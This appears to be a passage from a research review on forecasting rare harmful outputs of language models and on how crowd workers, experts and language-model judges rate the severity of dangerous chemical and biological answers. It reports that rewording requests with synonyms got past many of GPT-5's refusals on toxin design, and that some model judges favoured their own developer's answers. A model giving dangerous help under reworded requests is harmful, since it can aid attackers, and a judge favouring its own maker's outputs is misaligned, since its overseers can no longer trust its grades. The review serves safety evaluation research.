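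The rewording experiment was also short of catastrophic examples. The model that wrote the new versions refused to reword four questions, all related to biosecurity, so the experiment did not include them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what would happen with far more queries than a developer can test. They measured each query's probability p of producing a target output, which is usually above zero even if the output never appears in an ordinary test. They then transformed p into a score:

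ψ = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the highest scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

In an invented example that follows such a line exactly, the worst of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing the target output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance, so −log p has halved. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a 10% chance and the worst of 100,000 about a 32% chance.

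The team tested this with questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, although the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

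These forecasts are useful, but the task was easier than forecasting real misuse. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, while real users and attackers change their behaviour. Most experiments also measured only the probability of one fixed sentence or an informative keyword, so they did not count other correct instructions.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found that the same forecasting method underestimated the highest score in deployment for all eleven language models tested on a collection of toxic prompts. This can happen when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The paper proposes training models so that forecasts from a small set of inputs match the worst results on a larger set, and this made the forecasts much more accurate. The training can only use inputs the developer already has, so it may not help with a completely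 new kind of request.

The best estimator also depends on which errors matter more. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, six steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. The method usually did best when underestimates and overestimates were penalized similarly. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better.

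### How often is not how bad

Methods for estimating rare outputs measure how often harmful outputs occur, not how much harm each one could do. They require a definition of harmful output in advance, and they usually treat every output that meets it the same.

Angell and colleagues used a judge that scored answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, but they labeled every score of 0.75 or more "harmful" and every lower score "not harmful". Help with a deceptive email therefore counted the same as help with a bomb. Jones and colleagues made separate forecasts for different substances, but a 1% chance of instructions for chlorine gas would look the same as a 1% chance of instructions for something far deadlier. Parulekar and Liu let the user set a higher penalty for underestimates. This is a sensible way to allow for severe harm, but the user has to know how severe the harm is.

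The word "severity" can obscure the difference between how likely an output is and how much harm it could do. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* credits the earlier forecasting method with predicting the severity of the worst failures. In its experiment on toxic prompts, however, the score was the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word, not a measure of how many people the answer could hurt.

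Statistical methods can forecast the magnitude of rare events as well as their frequency when that magnitude can be measured. Engineers can extrapolate from past floods because they have records of water levels. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a model's resource consumption, which a computer can measure directly, will exceed a high limit. Even so, the estimates varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts.

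A developer could apply the same mathematics to a classifier's severity scores, but the classifier's errors would carry over into the forecast. If the classifier gives a dryly worded weapons protocol a score of 1 out of 4, the protocol will count as a mild output in the forecast.

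## What crowd workers and experts can judge

Severity labels depend on people, who either assign them directly or write the rubrics and check the results. When raters disagree, the usual remedy is to add more raters and average their scores. This works well if their mistakes are random, but it fails if most of them lack the same knowledge.

### Random disagreement and shared ignorance

Suppose five people rate the severity of a dry technical answer from 0 to 10. The answer would fix a real problem in making a weapon, so the right score is 10. One rater has the training to recognise this and gives it a 10. The other four see routine laboratory advice and give it a 2. The average is

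(10 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 3.6

All five give a vivid but useless threat a 5, so the threat ranks above the technical answer.

If one in five raters in the pool would recognise the hazard, adding raters brings the average closer to 3.6, not 10.

| Raters | Expected average | Typical error around that average | Chance that the hazard ranks above the threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 26% |
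| 50 | 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 3.6 | 0.14 | Practically zero |

A panel of five sometimes includes two or more informed people by luck, which raises the average to at least 5.2. A panel of 50 would need at least 19 informed people to get the order right, but the expected number is 10, so it will almost certainly get the order wrong.

More generally, let b be the error that raters share on average and σ the spread of their individual scores. The expected squared error of an average over n raters is

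b² + σ²/n

Here b is −6.4 and σ is 3.2, so the mean squared error with n raters is about 41 + 10/n. Going from five raters to 500 reduces it by less than 5%. If the disagreement were purely random, b would be zero and the same change would reduce the error by 99%.

A classifier trained on the averages with a squared-error penalty does best by predicting 3.6 for this kind of answer and 5 for the threat, so it learns the wrong order. Training on the most common score, which is 2 for this kind of answer, would be even worse. Some statistical methods give more weight to reliable raters, but they usually infer reliability from agreement with other raters, and here the only informed rater disagrees with everyone else.

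Taking the highest score would catch a hazard that only one rater recognized, but one rater's mistake could also set the final score. If five raters each mistakenly gave a 10 to 5% of harmless texts, independently of one another, about 23% of harmless texts would end up with a 10. A developer needs to know which rater understands the subject, but can't tell from the ratings alone.

### Crowds and trained raters on ordinary harms

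Several studies of everyday content have compared crowd workers with people who have more training. *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) used three kinds of rater to label 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless: ten students, GPT-4-Turbo, and crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The paper calls the students "domain experts", but they were communication and digital media majors who had learned its harm categories for the project.

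The students labeled 78% of the videos harmful, crowd workers 65% and GPT-4-Turbo 54%. All three agreed on only about 29% of the videos. Measured against the students' labels as ground truth, GPT-4-Turbo had an AUROC of 0.70 and the crowd workers had 0.52, barely better than guessing.

This is weak evidence that ordinary people cannot recognise harm. The crowd workers spent a median of 18 minutes on 25 videos, or about 44 seconds each, and agreed poorly with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21). The categories included clickbait and online gameplay, which many people would not consider harmful without instructions. The gap probably reflects the crowd workers' haste and the experts' training in one particular definition of harm at least as much as any difference in knowledge.

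A study of German TikTok comments is more favorable to crowd workers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers whether comments on political parties' videos were hostile to immigrants. In a first attempt with a single yes/no question, ten workers hardly agreed (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). The team then replaced it with two questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A new group of six workers agreed much more, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 in the pilot and 0.43 in the main round.

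An independent expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers.

| Comments | Number | Expert agreed with the crowd majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd unanimous | 81 | 96.3% |
| Crowd split | 39 | 71.8% |
| All | 120 | 88.3% |

The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with each other. This would be expected if each worker makes different mistakes, many of which a majority vote would remove. The check involved only one expert and a small sample, but it supports using crowds for this kind of task.

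Of the expert's 14 disagreements with the majority, 11 were on comments that had already split the crowd. This suggests that a developer could save expert time by sending only the split cases to an expert and accepting the crowd's ratings on the rest. The method would not work reliably for the technical answer in the example above, because about half the time three raters from that pool would all give it a 2, and it would not go to an expert.

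Raters can all miss the same harm even when recognizing it takes no scientific knowledge. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026), in *Harm is not Universal*, generated 2,400 images of people with dwarfism and of people who are blind or have low vision. General-purpose safety detectors passed every image. Five experts on disability judged 37.5% of the first group and 32.2% of the second harmful, for instance because they showed blind people wearing blindfolds during everyday activities. The experts applied guidelines that the detectors had never learned, so part of the gap comes from different definitions of harm. Still, a vote among the detectors would have unanimously passed every image, including the roughly 800 that the experts judged harmful.

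### How people do on expert questions

Many crowd workers know enough about a language and its politics to judge a hostile comment, but few people know enough to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work. Very few studies, if any, seem to have had lay people and specialists rate the danger of the same chemical or biological answers. Gupta and colleagues, for example, had only specialists grade their attack plans.

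The next best evidence comes from questions with known answers. Someone who cannot answer a question often struggles to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, although recognising an answer can be easier than producing it.

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with full access to the web got 34% right after spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% without the questions that they later considered flawed. GPQA exaggerates the gap between experts and non-experts for science in general, because most scientific questions are easier to look up. But the details that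 are hard to find are also the ones that would help a would-be attacker most.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang and colleagues used in their uplift study, contains questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. Even expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on it, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026).

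Experts score low even on questions within their own specialties. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that expert biologists who took the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, answering questions chosen to fit their individual fields, had a median score below 31%. Both tests are difficult by design, so the scores show that practical knowledge is very finely divided, not that virologists are bad at their jobs. The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so nobody knows how the same experts would do on the most dangerous questions.

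For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI ran a test that is closer to rating a model's answer. Each of the 108 questions introduced a glaring error into a published laboratory protocol, described the failed result and asked how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42%. They also knew that something had gone wrong, which a person rating a chatbot's answer would not know.

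The consensus of those scientists scored 54%, only 12 points above the median. Pooling worked much better in *ChemExplain* (2026), where eight chemists answered 600 multiple-choice questions. On average they got 73.3% right, but at least five of the eight chose the correct answer on 94.0% of the questions. If each chemist had an independent 73.3% chance on every question, at least five would be right on about 86% of them, so their gaps in knowledge overlapped less than chance would predict. One of them scored 94.1% in his own field.

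The chemists' wrong answers were also scattered. On 414 questions, two or three of them were wrong, and on 321 of those they did not all pick the same wrong answer. A vote helps here because most of the panel knows the answer and the mistakes are spread over different answers. On a question that only one member in five can answer, the vote may hide that person's knowledge.

Language models now beat specialists on several of these tests. The model Beam scored 52% on the virology test and 61% on the pathogen test. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the 198 hardest GPQA questions. A model may therefore answer scientific questions more accurately than most of the people who check its answers, but judging how much harm a text could do takes more than scientific knowledge.

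### Errors that most annotators miss

In one medical study, whole groups of raters overlooked the same problems. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers then checked each section of an answer for factual errors.

These annotators agreed unanimously on 1,339 of 1,741 sections, and they found an error in only six of those. Cecil and Freedman then had medical experts review 834 sections, including 402 that the annotators had disagreed about and 389 that only a language-model judge had flagged. The experts found errors in most of the 834. Measured against the revised labels, an individual annotator had caught only about 21% of the errors. All three groups of annotators, including the medical professionals, had missed most of them.

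The language-model judge's precision was 2% when measured against the annotators' unanimous labels, but 90% when measured against the revised labels. A developer with only the first set of labels would probably have discarded a good detector for raising too many false alarms. A classifier that catches dangerous technical answers could look just as bad if nobody who labelled the test set recognised the danger.

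The 21% figure probably exaggerates the annotators' ignorance. Some mistakes must have been lapses of attention, since a wrong phrase is easy to miss in a long and mostly correct answer. The experts also counted some faulty citations and missing information as errors, although the annotators' instructions had left these out. The experts read the judge's comments before settling on a label, so a persuasive but wrong comment could have swayed them. But many of the missed errors were serious. The medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgements, before they had seen any comments.

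### Agreement on rare labels

Developers often publish a measure of agreement between raters as evidence that their labels are good. Like accuracy, raw agreement can be high simply because most texts are harmless. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts the raters agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates.

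Kappa can also be misleading. Suppose two raters each recognise 80% of harmful texts, wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently.

| Share of texts that are harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive specific agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The raters are equally skilled in both rows. Kappa is lower in the second row because chance agreement rises to about 95%, which leaves little room for the raters to exceed it. Someone who saw only the two kappas would probably conclude that the second pair of raters was much worse.

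The last column ignores the texts that both raters consider harmless:

positive specific agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of texts that both raters flag, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them flags. The result is the chance that when one rater flags a text, the other does too. This chance also falls when harmful texts are rare, but it remains easy to interpret. In the second row, about three quarters of all flags are on texts that the other rater did not flag, which matters to anyone who plans to train on those labels.

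Kappa and positive specific agreement are close when there are only two labels and the harmful class is rare, but they can differ greatly on a severity scale. Suppose two raters sort 1,000 texts into mild, serious and catastrophic. They agree on 500 mild texts and 490 serious ones. Each also labels five texts catastrophic that the other labels serious. Kappa is 0.98, which is usually considered excellent, but positive specific agreement for the catastrophic label is zero.

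Published results show that annotators can agree on most cases overall but rarely agree on which cases are positive. *TherapyGym* (2026) compared a language-model judge with expert annotators on safety violations by therapy chatbots. For violations involving abuse, they agreed on 92 of 97 cases (95%), but positive specific agreement was only 0.44 because the judge flagged seven cases and the experts two. For medical advice, they agreed on all 97 cases because neither flagged any, so their agreement is no evidence that either would recognise a violation. In Cecil and Freedman's data, pairs of first-pass annotators agreed 85% of the time, but positive specific agreement, calculated from their counts, was 0.23.

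None of these statistics can detect when both raters overlook a dangerous text. Raw agreement and kappa count the shared mistake as agreement, and positive specific agreement leaves it out. A developer could find such mistakes by planting texts of known severity among the others. Hakimi and colleagues planted simpler checks that told workers which answers to select. Those checks catch workers who aren't reading, but they miss workers who read carefully and don't understand the text.

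### The limits of experts

Having only specialists label technical material is difficult, mainly because there are few of them. Gupta and colleagues recruited 67 specialists, and each attack plan needed four to six reviews. *FUSE* (2026), a test of dangerous capabilities, checked its scores with three experts. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the human score of 43.3% on a set of chemistry questions related to weapons comes from two people. Labelling 100,000 training texts at five minutes each would take one expert about four years of full-time work.

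Experts also disagree with one another. When two medical experts reviewed the same section for Cecil and Freedman, they agreed 81% of the time. Pairs of professional fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. In 12% of judgements, the medical experts said they would need to do more research. Gupta and colleagues expected large disagreements and brought in another reviewer when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood.

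Some disagreement between raters comes from differences in strictness, which are hard to correct for. One of Hakimi and colleagues' crowd workers called 37% of comments hostile in the main round, while the others ranged from 16% to 29%. Subtracting a fixed amount from the strict worker's rate would not have fixed this, because the rate was 40 percentage points above the others' on comments about welfare and economic competition but almost the same on clear-cut comments. A chemist and a virologist could easily differ in the same way, each being stricter about the hazards they know best.

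Secrecy makes it harder to use the experts who know most, as Anthropic's work with the NNSA showed. Researchers also have good reasons to withhold the most dangerous examples from publication, but this prevents outside specialists from checking the labels.

Finally, unlike doctors, who can see whether a patient recovers, experts on mass-casualty weapons almost never find out whether they were right, because nobody can test an attack plan.

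The historical record provides only a rough check on the experts' estimates. Gupta and colleagues cite a database with 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. None caused 100 or more casualties, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.3% on the success rate. The scientific experts' average estimate for the biological plans, 2.6%, is compatible with that bound, but the 19.6% average from the experts on terrorist operations is far above it. Of 387 chemical plots, 11 (about 3%) caused at least 100 casualties, while the two groups' estimates averaged 11% and 19%.

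This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the experts were too pessimistic. Past plotters did not have these plans or help from a language model, and they may have chosen other agents and targets. The comparison also concerns whole plans, and no similar record exists for single answers from a chatbot.

### Sequences that nobody can read

Biological sequences are probably the hardest outputs for human raters to judge. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain, so the string for a toxin contains no alarming words. Even a specialist would usually need software or a database to tell a new toxin from a meaningless string.

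Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested whether language models produce such sequences. They gave 32 models 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins and passed the answers through three filters:

1. The model complied with the request.
2. The answer contained a sequence that resembles natural proteins and that software predicts will fold into a stable shape.
3. A separate program predicted that the sequence is toxic.

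Depending on the model, between zero and 50.7% of requests led to an answer that passed all three filters. Quan and colleagues also asked language models to judge the answers as text. The best judge caught only 17.5% of the sequences that had passed.

Refusal rates were also a poor guide to how often a model's answers passed the filters, with a correlation of −0.05 across the 32 models. Ten models never refused, and their pass rates ranged from zero to 24.4%. A rater who checked only for refusals would have marked all ten as equally unsafe, although some wrote plausible toxins and others wrote nonsense.

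These results depend entirely on computer predictions. Nobody made the proteins, and passing the filters does not show that a sequence would work in a living body. The toxicity filter also excluded few sequences. Among models with a pass rate of at least 1%, it classed a median of 95.3% of the sequences as toxic, so most of the selection came from the second filter. The label "toxic" also does not measure severity. The requests were based on toxins from arthropods, molluscs, reptiles and bacteria, which differ enormously in how many people they could harm. Quan and colleagues did not test human experts, so the claim that people would do badly is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

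Their own safeguard avoids the problem by checking the request instead of the sequence. They trained a small classifier on 300 requests for toxins and 300 for harmless proteins, and it blocked 98.9% of the 631 test requests. This works because the requests describe in words what the protein should do. When they disguised requests as legitimate research, detection fell to 92.0%. Rewording also got past many of GPT-5's refusals. The model had declined 97.5% of the original requests, but when synonyms replaced some of the words in 50 requests, 52% of its answers passed all three filters.

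Human labels add very little when the request looks innocent and the answer is a string of letters. Specialised software can at least make a prediction, but someone first has to recognise that the answer needs checking.

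## How far language-model judges agree with experts

The best language models now beat specialists on several science tests, so they might also grade dangerous answers better than the people who usually label them. They can read millions of answers, and Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that automated grading takes less than a thousandth as much time and money as grading by non-expert humans.

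If a strong model could grade severity well, a developer could train a small classifier on its grades and need far fewer experts. But the developer would first have to check the model's grades against experts' grades.

### Three kinds of agreement

Studies of language-model judges measure whether judges agree with each other, whether they rank texts in the same order as experts, and whether they give the same scores as experts. A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the others. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

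| Text | Experts | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vivid threat with no method | 5 | 70 | 75 | 45 |
| General description of a weapon | 20 | 60 | 62 | 55 |
| Partial protocol | 60 | 40 | 45 | 80 |
| Dry, working protocol | 95 | 20 | 22 | 98 |

Judges A and B agree almost perfectly with each other, but they rank the texts in the opposite order from the experts. Judge C ranks the texts in the same order as the experts, but its scores are 24.5 points too high on average. A developer could use Judge C to decide which texts an expert should read first. Judge C would work less well with a rule that escalates every text scoring above 50, because its scores would escalate three texts and the experts' scores only two.

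Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely raters agree on the order of the texts. To measure agreement on the scores themselves, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. The ICC falls if one rater is consistently stricter than another, even if both rank the texts the same way.

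### An expert check on chemistry and biology

*FUSE* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with experts as judges of chemical and biological answers. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer up to 25 points each for how complete it was, how easily someone could carry it out, how accessible the materials were, and how far it went beyond public knowledge. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 of the same answers without knowing which model had written each answer or seeing GPT-4o-mini's scores.

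| Comparison | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts with each other | ICC | 0.853 |
| Judge with the experts' average, order | Spearman | 0.627 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.79) |
| Judge with the experts' average, absolute score | ICC | 0.506 |
| Judge with the experts' average, absolute score | Average gap | Judge 18.4 points higher |
| Five other judges with the main judge, order | Spearman | 0.42 to 0.58 |

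If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.627 means that the judge and the experts put about 72% of pairs in the same order, with an interval of 63% to 80%. The judge was clearly better than chance, but it probably got more than a quarter of pairs wrong.

Disagreement among the experts explains little of this. When one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.853, the average of three has a reliability of

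3 × 0.853 / (1 + 2 × 0.853) ≈ 0.95

A judge that knew the right score for every answer could therefore have reached a correlation of about 0.97 (the square root of 0.95).

The absolute scores were worse. Subtracting 18.4 points from every score would remove the average error, but many scores would still be far off, because about 95% of the original scores fell between 14 points below the experts' scores and 50 points above them. Shifting or stretching the scale also cannot correct the ranking, because it never moves one answer past another.

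The gap was much smaller for the most harmful answers. The judge's median score was 31.7 points too high on answers that most experts considered safe, 25.5 points too high on borderline answers, and only 2.3 points too high on unsafe ones. This suggests that the judge did not systematically underrate the worst answers, but it also means that the judge compressed the scale, giving harmless technical answers scores much closer to those of dangerous ones than the experts did. Almost any judge whose scores only partly track the experts' would show a gap that shrinks as the experts' scores rise.

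The pattern reversed when the judge scored how well a model had resisted harmful requests over a whole conversation. Its scores were 3.5 points too high for conversations that the experts considered safe and 46.0 points too high for unsafe ones. The smaller gap on harmful answers may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

GPT-4o-mini, the main judge, is a small model from 2024, and a current frontier model could do much better. The study used five other judges, most of them newer, but compared the experts' scores only with GPT-4o-mini's, so it did not test whether newer models agree more closely with experts. GPT-4o-mini also seemed to favour OpenAI's models. It scored their answers 7.9 points above the other judges' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points above for other developers' models. The average harm scores of the 12 models in the study spanned only 8.6 points, so a bias of this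 size could change their ranking.

Unusually, the main judge agreed more closely with the experts than with the other judges. One likely reason is that the average of three experts' scores is less noisy than a single judge's scores. The comparison with the other judges also used a larger sample of 360 answers.

None of the four properties that the experts and the judge scored measures how many people an answer could help harm, so the scores are not quite severity scores in that sense. The property closest to uplift is how far an answer goes beyond public knowledge, and the experts agreed on it least. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.535 for this property, compared with 0.817 for the total score, and one expert gave more than twice as many points for it as the others. Even a judge that copied these experts perfectly would therefore give an unreliable estimate of uplift.

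The questions were also mostly mild. Of the 200 in the full set, 84 came from a laboratory safety test and 66 from a test on ordinary laboratory protocols, while only three concerned chemical warfare agents. The correlation of 0.627 is therefore mainly evidence of how well a weak judge rates the practical usefulness of technical answers. It is much weaker evidence about whether the judge can rank catastrophic ones.

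### Judges that make the same mistakes

In several other studies, language models agreed with each other much more than with people. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), three small models answered 984 prompts designed to draw out harmful content. Pairs of students ranked the three answers to each prompt by harmfulness, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Two of the paper's authors ranked the answers to 85 of the prompts as experts.

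The team used rank-biased overlap to measure agreement, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for more similar rankings. The measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so differences between the values are more informative than the values themselves.

| Compared on the 85 prompts | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Large models with each other | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| Students with experts | 0.66 |
| Large models with students | 0.53 to 0.67 |
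| Large models with experts | 0.44 to 0.57 |

Atil and colleagues conclude that the models' ratings match each other but not those of students or experts. That conclusion is a little too strong for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose ratings agreed with the students' (0.67) about as well as the experts' ratings did. Llama 3.1 70B did worst. In one example about robbing someone, it gave the highest harm rating to an answer that only described the setting and left out how to approach the victim.

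This study provides little evidence about technical knowledge. It covered everyday harms such as discrimination, offensive language and leaks of personal information, and deliberately left out factual errors because raters would have needed outside knowledge to spot them. The models therefore could not benefit from knowing more science than the people.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

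n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The team tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, the collection that Ji and colleagues labelled for safety. The judges picked the answer preferred in the collection's labels 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Three judges were therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.60, or about 1.7.

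A majority vote among the three judges was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single judge. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open models raised the panel's effective number of independent judges to 3.1, but the vote was still right only 71.3% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be errors in the labels. If the judges are right about a pair and the label is wrong, the calculation counts their correct answers as a shared mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels on another dataset made little difference, but labelers' mistakes are not random when they all lack the same knowledge.

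Language-model judges also sometimes disagree with each other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found generally low agreement on operational misuse and substantially higher agreement on violence and extremism. Judges may agree least about practical help with causing harm, which is the kind of output that matters most for weapons.

### A near-perfect match in finance

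*ExpGuard* reports much better results. It describes a classifier for harmful content in finance, medicine and law, where technical terms can hide the harm. For example, a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations may sound harmless to someone who doesn't know that a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max labelled each text as harmless or as one of 13 kinds of harm. The team kept a text only if at least two models chose the same label, which removed 4.8% of the specialised texts. They also removed texts whose label contradicted their intended purpose, such as a prompt written to be harmful that the models labelled harmless.

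Several of the paper's authors, who had worked in banking, then checked the labels on the financial part of the test set. Cohen's kappa between the models and these experts was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. The team took this agreement as support for the medical and legal labels too, but no doctors or lawyers checked those.

The result is good evidence that models can recognise specialised harms that ordinary annotators would miss, but weaker evidence that they can replace experts on hard cases. The experts revised labels the models had already assigned, and people tend not to change a plausible label. The filters had also removed many of the texts on which experts and models would be most likely to disagree. The labels only separated harmful texts from harmless ones, so the experts never had to decide which of two harmful texts was worse.

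### Why the results differ so much

Agreement depends heavily on which texts the researchers include. Judges can easily agree that a refusal is safer than a complete set of instructions, but have more trouble agreeing on which of two sets of instructions is more dangerous. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two language models scored 140 responses that included both refusals and harmful answers, and their harm scores correlated at 0.866. *FUSE* removed refusals before scoring harm, and its judges' correlations were only 0.42 to 0.58.

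A standard formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of r with the experts' scores across a wide range of texts. In a narrower set, where the experts' scores have only a fraction u of the original spread, the correlation becomes

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

if the judge's random errors stay the same size. With r = 0.90 and u = 0.4, it falls to 0.64. A judge with an excellent correlation on ordinary traffic could therefore be mediocre at ranking the most dangerous outputs among themselves.

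Agreement also depends on how much the rubric leaves to opinion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested the same five judges on the same answers with three rubrics. On the rubric with checkable criteria, the judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other. On the two subjective rubrics, the figures were only 58% and 66%. Judges can check whether a protocol contains a particular step, but how much that step would help an attacker is much more a matter of opinion.

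The choice of statistic can make the same judge look good or bad. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of harmful responses from AI counsellors, a model agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Comparing average scores can hide even more disagreement, because a judge's overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. For *LabCompiler* (2026), two experts scored a sample of model responses about laboratory protocols, and their average score was within 1.8 percentage points of the judge's on every task. The judge could still have been badly wrong on individual responses.

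Low agreement between a judge and people can also result from disagreement among the people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. But the three human annotators barely agreed with each other on one of the criteria, how comprehensive an analysis was (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09). The experts in *FUSE* agreed with each other much more, so disagreement among them is a weaker explanation for the judge's low agreement with them.

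### Expert checks on current models

Language-model judges agree with experts most closely on some tasks that have a detailed answer key or rubric. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI agents investigate and repair computer systems after a break-in. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro graded the agents' work, and a security expert graded a sample with the same rubric. The judges' average score correlated with the expert's at 0.96 and was almost equal to it. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems recognise and respond to physical risks, found a kappa of 0.86 to 0.87 between GPT-5 and the consensus of two experts, who used the same reference answers.

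In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers to medical questions in their own specialties. Three current language models made the same comparisons, for which there was no answer key. The answers came from these three models and a fourth AI system.

The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking of the systems and the physicians', averaged over five criteria, was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges gave −0.07, worse than either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

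These numbers are rough because four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.33. The physicians also agreed only modestly with each other on individual answers. Still, the result suggests that a newer model, or a panel of them, won't necessarily rank answers as specialists do.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a smaller study, suggests the opposite. Experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be chance, but a model judge may sometimes be closer to the expert consensus than a typical expert is.

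In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in preliminary tests that an automated grader matched biology experts when it used the experts' rubrics, and they called for a more rigorous study. Dev and colleagues later tested simple prompts on 48 biology answers that three experts with doctorates had graded. Their best grader matched the experts' scores about as closely as three people with at most introductory college biology did, or more closely, but that is a weak test for a method meant to replace experts. Both studies graded how well an answer met scientific criteria, which is only part of how dangerous it is.

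No published study appears to have compared a 2026 frontier model's severity ratings of chemical or biological answers with those of specialists. The results on cybersecurity and medicine suggest that such a model would agree closely with experts if they had already written down what to look for, but that agreement would be less predictable if the model had to make the overall judgement itself.

### What a decisive test would need

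A decisive test of whether language-model judges agree with experts would use the strongest current models from several developers, and specialists who score each text without seeing the models' scores. It would need many texts from the dangerous end of the scale, including dryly worded corrections to laboratory steps, because a judge could get a high overall correlation just by separating refusals from instructions. The scale would have to record how many people could be harmed with an answer's help, separately from how actionable the answer is and how much uplift it gives.

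The sample would also have to be much larger. With 50 answers, the interval around the correlation in *FUSE* runs from 0.38 to 0.79. Narrowing it to about 0.05 on either side would require around 600 answers. If four specialists spent half an hour on each, the work would take 1,200 hours in total. Gupta and colleagues recruited 12 technical experts in chemistry and 12 in biology for their study of attack plans, and 24 experts could finish the work in about 50 hours each. This would be expensive but feasible for a large AI company.

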